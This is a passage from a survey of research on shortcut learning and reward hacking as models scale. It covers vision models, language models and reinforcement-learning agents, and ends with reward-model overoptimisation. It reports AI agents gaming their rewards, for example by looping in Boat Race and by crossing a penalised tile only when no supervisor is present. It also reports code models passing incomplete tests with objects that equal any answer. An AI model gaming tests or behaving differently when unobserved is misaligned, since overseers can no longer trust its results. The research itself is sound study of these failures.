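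| Share of exceptions | Starting weight 0.001 | Starting weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 370 updates | about 140 updates |
| 0.1% | about 11,400 updates | about 4,700 updates |

A starting weight a hundred times larger cuts the delay by more than half, but the delay is still long when exceptions are rare. As the share of exceptions approaches zero, the delay grows without limit for either starting weight. This matches what Tu and colleagues saw when they removed the exceptions.

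Pretraining can make spurious features more available too. CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions, can classify images without further training. Researchers give it a caption for each possible answer and take the one that best fits the image. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that CLIP had learned both core features and shortcuts in pretraining, and often used the shortcuts. In a test of telling crabs from spiders, it correctly classified only 42% of the spiders photographed on a beach.

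### Texture and shape in large vision models

In ordinary photographs, either an object's shape or its surface texture may be enough to recognise it. Researchers separate the two with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People usually classify these images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, tend to classify them by texture.

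*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on cue-conflict images and 16 other sets of altered pictures. The networks' training sets ranged from one million to one billion images. Larger training sets improved accuracy on the altered pictures more than newer architectures did. A vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average. Several approaches also made networks rely more on shape, but none brought them to the human level.

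Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, built a vision transformer more than five times the size of the largest earlier one of its type. They report that it matched human preferences between shape and texture better than any previous model. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) describes the shape bias of such large transformers as comparable to people's, and reports that CLIP models relied less on texture than models trained on labelled images.

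Adding parameters may not have caused this change. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) found no relationship between shape bias and parameter count across several architectures. A small transformer had a shape bias of 29%, compared with 26% for a convolutional network about five times its size.

Shape bias can rise even if a network recognises no more shapes than before. It is the percentage of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network gives the shape's label on 30% of images and the texture's label on 60%, its shape bias is 33%. If the texture figure falls to 30% and the shape figure stays the same, the shape bias rises to 50%. *FlexiViT* (2022) reports that transformers that divided images into larger patches had a greater shape bias, mainly because they recognised fewer textures. A model can therefore rely less on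 a spurious feature without getting better at using the core feature.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that even very different networks tended to get the same pictures wrong, and these were often not the ones that people got wrong. Training on more data brought the networks' errors closer to people's on some of the tests. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a similar agreement among 89 vision models. For each type of object, it measured how much worse a model did when the usual spurious cues were missing. These drops followed a similar pattern across objects from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.69. This suggests that many of the models had learned the same cues from their data.

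### Animals against unusual backgrounds

The CounterAnimal dataset, introduced in 2024, tests CLIP's apparent robustness with wildlife photographs sorted by whether the animal appears against a common or an uncommon background for its species. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP models did reasonably well on the common backgrounds and significantly worse on the uncommon ones, and that the dataset's creators concluded the models relied partly on the background.

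The photographs are unedited, so the test is realistic, but the gap is difficult to explain because an animal in an unusual place might also be further away or harder to see. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot account for the whole gap.

Waterbirds avoids this problem because its backgrounds are pasted in. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on it without further training. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIPpy, a model trained on only 12 million captioned images, was less sensitive to the background. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that more data made CLIP worse, but CLIP still relied on the shortcut after training on 400 million images.

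Size seems to help within the CLIP family. *From What to How* (2025) gave several CLIP models pictures of an object and pictures of only things associated with it. Larger models were consistently better at ranking the pictures of the object above the others. They were also better at telling the object from unrelated ones, so the result may reflect greater general skill. The result doesn't establish how much changing the background alters the larger models' answers.

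Researchers were still using CounterAnimal in 2026, often to test proposed remedies. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses it to create a harder problem, in which each of two similar species appears against only one background during training, and part of the test swaps the backgrounds. Any tendency to rely on the animal rather than the background must therefore come from the model's pretraining.

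### Shortcuts inside a prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. They can also learn shortcuts through this process, which is called in-context learning. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) asked models to classify reviews as positive or negative after seeing four examples. They added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every example with a particular label, then added the same sentence to test reviews with the opposite label.

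The experiments used two model families, GPT-2 and OPT. The table gives results for the OPT models on SST2 (film reviews) and CR (product reviews). The "misled" columns give accuracy when the added sentence pointed to the wrong label.

| Parameters | SST2, original → misled | Drop in points | CR, original → misled | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90.1% → 68.3% | 21.8 | 90.1% → 40.3% | 49.8 |
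| 2.7 billion | 86.1% → 58.8% | 27.4 | 89.3% → 30.7% | 58.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 93.5% → 69.9% | 23.6 | 89.0% → 39.8% | 49.2 |
| 13 billion | 96.0% → 62.3% | 33.7 | 92.3% → 57.7% | 34.6 |

On SST2, the model with 13 billion parameters was 3.5 points more accurate than the one with 2.7 billion when the shortcut was misleading, but it did not rely on the shortcut less. The misleading sentence lowered its accuracy by 33.7 points, compared with 27.4 for the smaller model. As a share of original accuracy, the loss was 35% for the larger model and 32% for the smaller one.

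Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in prompts. Their results support this only as a tendency. The drop in performance was larger for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 1.3-billion one on three of the four datasets, but much smaller on the fourth, CR. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's result on SST2 doesn't fit a steady trend either.

The models were very sensitive to the added sentence. When Tang and colleagues gave eight examples, putting the sentence in one of them lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. Adding it to the examples in the prompt but not to the test reviews usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so the drop did not occur simply because the sentence made the prompt harder to understand.

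Code-writing models show the same split between accuracy and reliance. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers had OpenAI's Codex models of different sizes continue code that either did or did not contain subtle bugs. Larger models wrote more correct code in both cases. But the gap between the two cases also grew with size, because larger models were better at continuing code in the same style as the code they were given, including its bugs.

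A more recent comparison found a weaker form of this pattern. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes to follow instructions, on data with either a weak or a strong spurious correlation. With direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the results on one task were:

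| Parameters | Accuracy, 10% spurious | Accuracy, 90% spurious | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 37.4% | 35.8% | 1.6 |
| 8 billion | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| 70 billion | 42.4% | 38.2% | 4.2 |

The largest model was the most accurate in both conditions, but its accuracy also dropped the most from one to the other. These differences were small, and the models' ranking depended on the training method. When the models were trained to imitate example answers from the more spurious data, the 70-billion-parameter model did worst, at 31.4%.

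### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Most of these models at least became more accurate overall as they got larger. In 2022 McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The models they tested spanned five orders of magnitude in training compute.

Two of the winning tasks placed a spurious pattern in the prompt. In Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten correctly labelled examples, and in all of them people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. The final question breaks this pattern. A man has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, an average loss of $46.70, but he wins. The right answer is that he should not have taken the bet.

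When asked whether a bet was worth taking, small models guessed, while larger ones picked up the pattern in the examples and judged the bet by its outcome, so their accuracy fell below chance. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a small model can score higher on this task simply because it can neither do the task nor find the shortcut.

The other task, Repetitive Algebra, gave nine easy equations with the same answer, then one with a different answer, and then a final equation with the same answer as the first nine. Some larger models copied the most recent answer instead of solving the final equation. Results varied a good deal between model families.

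*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated all 11 tasks with PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose, and on Repetitive Algebra it rose throughout.

One suggested explanation for accuracy that falls and then rises with model size is that the task contains an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real one. For example, a question might ask what a beagle is *not*. A small model guesses and is right half the time, while a medium-sized model that knows what a beagle is may overlook the negation and choose "dog".

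Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The recovery was also often incomplete, and on many of the six tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on the remaining four tasks.

Hindsight Neglect was a problem only briefly. GPT-4 did well on it and was almost perfect on Repetitive Algebra. A nearly perfect score leaves little room for reliance on the shortcut, so larger models had stopped following the pattern in the Repetitive Algebra prompt, though they might still follow a less obvious one.

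Researchers still find questions on which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 of them in standard tests of mathematics, reading, science and common sense. On these questions, small Llama models scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 billion to 405 billion parameters scored 41% to 54%. But the paper selected these questions because larger models did worse on them, and they made up 4% to 11% of each test. The selection also doesn't show that shortcuts caused the lower scores.

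### Accidental correlations in post-training

After pretraining, developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, such as one for coding and one for refusing harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from these datasets besides the intended behavior. It focuses mainly on Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, because its developers have published all its training data.

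The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answered ordinary questions with code if the questions used such formal language. Another set of about 250 examples taught it to correct false premises in questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After this training, it also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these corrections, or with more examples of true inventions, made the false denials less common.

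Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All three learned from the same example answers in the first stage of post-training, and the later stages were very similar. These similarities make the models an unusually good test of whether greater size removes a learned correlation.

Murray and colleagues measured reliance directly. They took a set of questions, added a feature that the model might have linked to some behaviour, and subtracted how often the behaviour occurred before from how often it occurred after. For example, they translated short English questions into Malay and counted how many more of the answers were very brief. They did this for three correlations across the three sizes:

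- Questions in Malay or Indonesian went with short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" went with code that had no introductory sentence.
- A mathematics problem with a story about a character went with one particular layout for the solution.

The 8-billion-parameter model had the most consistently strong response to these features, but all three sizes had clearly learned the correlations, and there was no obvious trend with size. These behaviours are not necessarily wrong answers, so an accuracy test might have missed them. The comparison covers only three correlations, and testing more of them might show a modest benefit from size.

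Other experiments confirm that training data mattered most. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in the style of a dataset that had taught Tülu 3 to extract facts and answer briefly. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which is about the same size as the smallest Tülu 3 but was trained on different data, hardly changed. In another test, adding mathematical typesetting to problems made Tülu 3 try to use a software library more often, even though it had no access to one and had to invent the output.

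The researchers compared versions of the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of post-training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some of these correlations grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear.

Murray and colleagues also searched for such failures in the leading commercial models of the time. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. For each model and type of failure, the researchers used an automated search to produce 75 prompts and counted how many caused the failure. For unjustified contradictions, the share fell with model size, from 52% for Haiku to 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus. But for unnecessary code, it was 28% for Haiku, 15% for Sonnet and 32% for Opus.

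These percentages come from a search designed to find failures, so they don't describe ordinary use. The three Claude models probably differ in more than size. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions it gives Claude in its own products, made the failures much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also scale a language model by letting it reason for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In one, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study and sleep and level of stress. In the real data, hours of study correlated more strongly with grades than any other feature did, at 0.73.

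Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 based its predictions mostly on hours of study. As the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several other models showed no clear trend. The researchers also let the models choose how long to reason and compared shorter with longer answers to the same question. In that test, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

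This shortcut differs from those in the Waterbirds and MultiNLI experiments because no training set for the task made sleep look more important than it was. The models had to rely on general ideas about what affects grades, and longer reasoning gave some of them more opportunity to find a plausible story about a less useful feature.

Irrelevant text had a similar effect on some models. Gema and colleagues asked simple questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and inserted unrelated statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length and the question contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% with its shortest reasoning to 30% with its longest. Some of that difference may arise because a model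 writes more when it is already confused. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

The failures that come with longer reasoning also differ from those that came with larger models. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that written-out reasoning improved PaLM's accuracy on most of these tasks.

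In the grade experiment, adding 8 or 16 other students and their actual grades to the prompt largely solved the problem. All the models made smaller errors, and for almost all of them the length of their reasoning stopped making much difference. The students were a random sample, so a model could learn from their grades that sleep and stress were poor predictors. In Hindsight Neglect, however, the examples had caused the failure, because the outcomes of all ten bets agreed with the shortcut.

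## More capable agents trained on the same flawed reward

Skalse and colleagues proved that agents can hack almost any flawed reward, but their theorem doesn't predict whether a more capable agent will do it more often. Researchers study this by training agents of different capability on the same flawed reward and measuring the true reward each achieves.

### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports such experiments in four simulated environments. The agents controlled some of the cars on a busy road, set a city's level of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane along a river in the Atari game Riverraid.

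The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, each paired with a true reward. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others replaced the intended quantity with a related one, or measured the intended quantity in only part of the environment. The researchers then varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

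| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | |
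| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Increasing the agent's size therefore made the outcome worse in five of the nine cases, and abruptly so in four of them. The researchers designed the proxies themselves, so these counts aren't an estimate of how often larger agents do worse in general.

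One of the sudden changes occurred in a task where cars merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true reward was based on average commute time, and the proxy reward on the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic didn't slow down.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and each has 4 km to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 80 km/h and arrive in 3 minutes. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 100 km/h and arrive in 2.4 minutes. The average speed rises from 80 to about 95 km/h, even counting the stopped car as 0 km/h. But if that car waits for an hour, the average commute rises from 3 minutes to about 5.

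Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition and warn that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller networks. They tried to detect it by comparing a network's actions with those of a small network that people had already checked. For the average-speed proxy, the checked network had one hidden layer of four units. They tested three versions of this detector on five of the traffic and COVID-19 tasks, and each version performed close to chance or worse on at least one task.

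Whether the larger agent did worse is sometimes debatable. In the COVID-19 simulation, it tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller agent, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because that reward included a political penalty for imposing restrictions while few people were visibly ill. The larger insulin agent used more insulin but reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, so a doctor might prefer its treatment even if it cost more. At the prices the researchers assumed ($0.32 per unit and $1,350 per emergency visit), the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so.

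In Riverraid, more capable agents earned a higher true reward, which was the game's score. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and shot less, but they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high proxy reward.

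### Capability other than size

Larger networks aren't always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things:

- **Training time:** A Riverraid agent trained on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight at first improved on both rewards. With more training, its true reward fell.
- **Precision of control:** The researchers rounded a car's acceleration to multiples of a fixed amount and then made that amount smaller. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.
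- **Quality of information:** More random testing gave the COVID-19 agent a better picture of infections. Its proxy reward hardly changed, and its true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid result suggests that a proxy can be harmless as agents become more capable by one measure but harmful as they become more capable by another, since the table lists no fall in true reward for larger networks trained on a proxy with the same flaw. In the control and information results, the agents gained almost nothing on the proxy. They apparently moved to a different solution that scored about as well but was worse for the designer.

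Checking that the proxy and true rewards usually agree would not have ruled out these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs, using networks from very early in training and networks at their highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained networks but still high in most cases, including some where the agent hacked the reward. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Proxy and true rewards with a very high correlation showed no hacking.

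### Language models in gridworlds

The networks in those experiments learned each task from scratch. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao trained pretrained language models on four of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. The models were Qwen2.5 assistants with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the grid drawn in text characters, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and a short history, but did not describe the goal or the reward. Training used a group-relative method that compared four trajectories at a time.

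Before training, all four models had proxy rewards between −24 and −36 in Boat Race. After training, models of every size stepped back and forth on one arrow tile instead of sailing around the track. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. The highest possible proxy reward was 25, because an episode lasted only 50 steps.

The results in a second gridworld, Absent Supervisor, depended more on size. A short path to the goal crosses a tile with a penalty of 30 points, and a longer path avoids it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. The proxy reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the true reward always includes it. The two smaller models ended with a true reward near 0, far below their proxy reward. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached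 a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10, while the third stalled. At 14 billion, the proxy reward was about 40 and the true reward about 25.

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the two rewards as narrowing at 14 billion parameters, but these rounded figures give a gap of about 15 at both sizes. The averages also suggest what changed. If an agent earns about 40 points before any penalty, the three obvious strategies give:

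| Strategy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross the tile | 40 − 15 = 25 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Cross it only when there is no supervisor | 40 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Always go around | 40 | 40 |

The 7-billion-parameter results match the first strategy, and the 14-billion-parameter results match crossing only when unsupervised. If this reading is right, the larger model did better on both rewards because it had learned to obey the rule when a supervisor was there to enforce it. However, other mixtures of behaviour could produce the same averages.

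In a third gridworld, Island Navigation, the proxy and true rewards are the same. The agent loses a point per step and should walk to a goal without falling into the water. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, which ended the episode quickly and lost them fewer points than wandering around. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but the result was not consistent across runs. In the fourth environment, Distributional Shift, training generally worked well, including at the two largest sizes.

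### Does competence cut off exploration?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to the models' initial competence. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on the first rewarding strategy it finds and never samples the intended one. Increasing the model's size doesn't make it explore more widely.

This explanation fits Island Navigation best, because reaching the goal would earn an agent far more than drowning. It is less convincing for Boat Race, where sampling a perfect lap would earn a model no more than stepping back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's average proxy reward of 40 suggests that it had already found the way around the tile, but it had no incentive to take that route when unsupervised.

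The attempted fixes are consistent with this objection. The researchers tried the following changes:

- They credited individual steps instead of whole episodes. This changed nothing in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation.
- They told the model to value exploration. In Absent Supervisor, it explored more at first and then returned to the same exploit.
- They gave it a history of ten steps instead of two, which did not help in Absent Supervisor either.
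- They rewarded less predictable output. A small bonus left the exploits in place, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

None of these changes makes the intended behaviour earn more than the exploit, so none could be expected to solve Boat Race. The results for the largest model are also preliminary. The researchers stopped its Boat Race and Absent Supervisor runs because of the cost, after more than 100 training steps but before training had fully converged. The other results at 7 and 14 billion parameters come from three runs each, too few to estimate how often the larger model escapes a failure.

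### Larger models without this training

Çağatan and Zhao also tested four stronger models in the gridworlds without training them there. The maximum scores in Boat Race were again 25 and 50:

| Model | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

The two Qwen3 models both have 235 billion parameters, so size can't explain why only one completed laps. The Thinking version reasons at length before each move. Allowing the Instruct version equally long answers did not improve its result, but telling it to complete laps raised its true reward to 22.0. GPT-5-mini improved from 12.7 to 21.2 when the researchers increased its reasoning effort.

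A low true reward here is not always a sign of gaming, especially since the prompt did not mention a reward. The first two models in the table scored badly on both measures, which looks more like incompetence. GPT-5-mini is a clearer case of gaming. Its proxy reward implies that it entered arrow tiles in the right direction about 20 times per episode, yet it advanced only 13 steps on net. In one episode, it wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, then kept doing so.

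A high true reward can also be misleading. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the true reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### A size threshold in programming tasks

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed. The tests were incomplete and left three known ways to cheat, such as returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. A complete set of tests, which the models never trained on, measured the true reward.

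The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. To measure whether the models understood such exploits, they showed each model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. A model's understanding score is the share of these solutions for which two other language models rated all three of its answers highly.

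| Parameters | Hack rate after training | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, with hacking becoming common only in models that can explain the exploit. But three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a gradual rise, and hacking could have become common anywhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Instruction training may also help explain the increase from 7 to 14 billion, because the 7-billion-parameter figures appear to come from a base model, while the 14-billion-parameter model had been trained to follow instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model with instruction training had an understanding score of 74%, close to the larger model's 78%.

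Training time also complicates the comparison, because a smaller model that learns more slowly might start hacking only after these runs ended. All the models had the same training budget, and even the 14-billion-parameter model took about 164 steps to reach a sustained hack rate of 25%. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%, while its score on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. If the researchers had stopped at step 100, they would have seen a model that was mostly solving the problems.

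Beigi and colleagues also took a model that was already hacking and switched it to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but its understanding score hardly changed. After 80 steps, they returned it to the incomplete tests, and within 22 steps it was again hacking at a sustained rate, now 25%. Training with the correct reward had reduced the hacking without removing the knowledge behind it.

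### Larger reward models

The proxies described so far were fixed rules or test suites. Developers of language models often use a reward model instead, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model can be made larger too, not just the agent, and this could close some of the loopholes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton separately varied the size of the reward model and the size of the language model trained against it. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling,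 which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, the top-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results varied a good deal between questions, but the average gold score over many questions followed a smooth curve that rose and then fell.

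The formulas for these curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The average gold score is approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. The second formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

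For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to calculate what the formula implies. The next table uses α = 1 and two made-up values of β:

| Number of answers n | d | Gold score with β = 0.25 | Gold score with β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Reducing β by a fifth raises the highest gold score by a quarter and delays the decline from about 150 answers to about 1,400. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, under both optimisation methods. A larger reward model therefore allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell, but the score still fell eventually.

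More training data for the reward model also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted preferences hardly better than chance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes a newer formula, in which performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit without more data. Doubling log M means squaring M, for instance from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. The formula fitted well for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model with 70 billion.

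### Larger models against the same judge

The size of the model being trained had little effect in experiments by Gao and colleagues, who compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence and had similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the judge faster, and they caution that two sizes are not enough to rule out a trend.

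*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and another language model judged which criteria the answer met. To measure exploitation, the researchers counted how many of the criteria this judge had newly accepted since the last check were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

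With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of wrongly accepted criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Using a stronger judge made much more difference than increasing model size. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% throughout training.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, whose larger networks often did worse. Part of the reason may be that Pan and colleagues varied size by a factor of at least 100, while the language models here differed by a factor of five or less. These language models were also already fluent before training began. If exploiting a judge takes some minimum skill, as the results of Beigi and colleagues suggest, even the smallest of them may have had it.

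A stronger judge didn't remove every problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare answers without seeing the rubric, these judges preferred the original model to the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model. Its answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics rewarded particular points and left out other important failures, so a judge could apply them correctly and still reward the wrong answer.

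### Eight reward models compared

A larger reward model isn't necessarily a better judge than a smaller one from a different developer or trained on different data. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on 967 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was good, and the other had a flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing reasoning step or caveat. Random guessing would pick the good answer half the time.

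| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% |

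The largest model did worse than two much smaller ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem. But the largest model did better than the other five, including the 1.8-billion-parameter version from its own family, which it beat by about 10 points.

The 20-billion-parameter model's deficit comes from the 226 pairs in which the bad answer responded to a related but different question. It chose correctly in 67% of these, compared with 81% and 92% for the two models that scored higher overall. On the remaining 741 pairs, it scored 83.9%, slightly ahead of their 83.3% and 81.6%. Every model did poorly on some kind of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2, for instance, chose the good answer in only 21% of the pairs where the bad one had lost its caveats.

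The test measures how well a reward model judges prepared answers, so it doesn't show how the model would perform against an agent that searches for its errors, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues then improved all eight models without enlarging or retraining them. A reward model's last step multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a fixed list of weights. The researchers compared the representations of good and flawed answers in cases where a model had chosen wrongly, then removed the directions this comparison identified from the weights. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, this raised the share of correct choices by an average of 21 percentage points. The smallest model improved from 53% to 86% and the largest from 73% to 88%. As with the bird classifiers that improved with a new last layer, much of the necessary information was already in the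 network. The largest model got slightly worse on off-topic answers, which the edit did not target, falling from 67% to 64%.

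## Test gaming by the largest language models

The agent that circled in CoastRunners had only the game and its score to learn from. A large language model can usually explain, from a short description of a task, what its designer wants. This should make specification gaming that comes from ignorance of the designer's intent rare, but a model may also take a loophole knowingly, and its general knowledge may help it find one.

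Dharna and colleagues describe several cases involving general language models. In one, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT model against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. The team accidentally optimised the GPT model too far, and it turned every story they tested into a description of a wedding party. The plot usually led there sensibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano suggested that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events.

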